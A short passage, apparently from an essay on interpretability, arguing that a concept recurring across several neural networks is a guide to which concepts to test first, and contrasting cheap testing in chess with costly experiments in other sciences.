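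Recurrence is therefore more useful for deciding what to test first than what to discard. Researchers could keep the remaining candidates and test them when doing so becomes easier. In chess, a computer can play thousands of games to find out whether an idea wins, without a grandmaster or a second AlphaZero. In a science where each test requires a new experiment, many true concepts that only one network has found may go untested for a long time.
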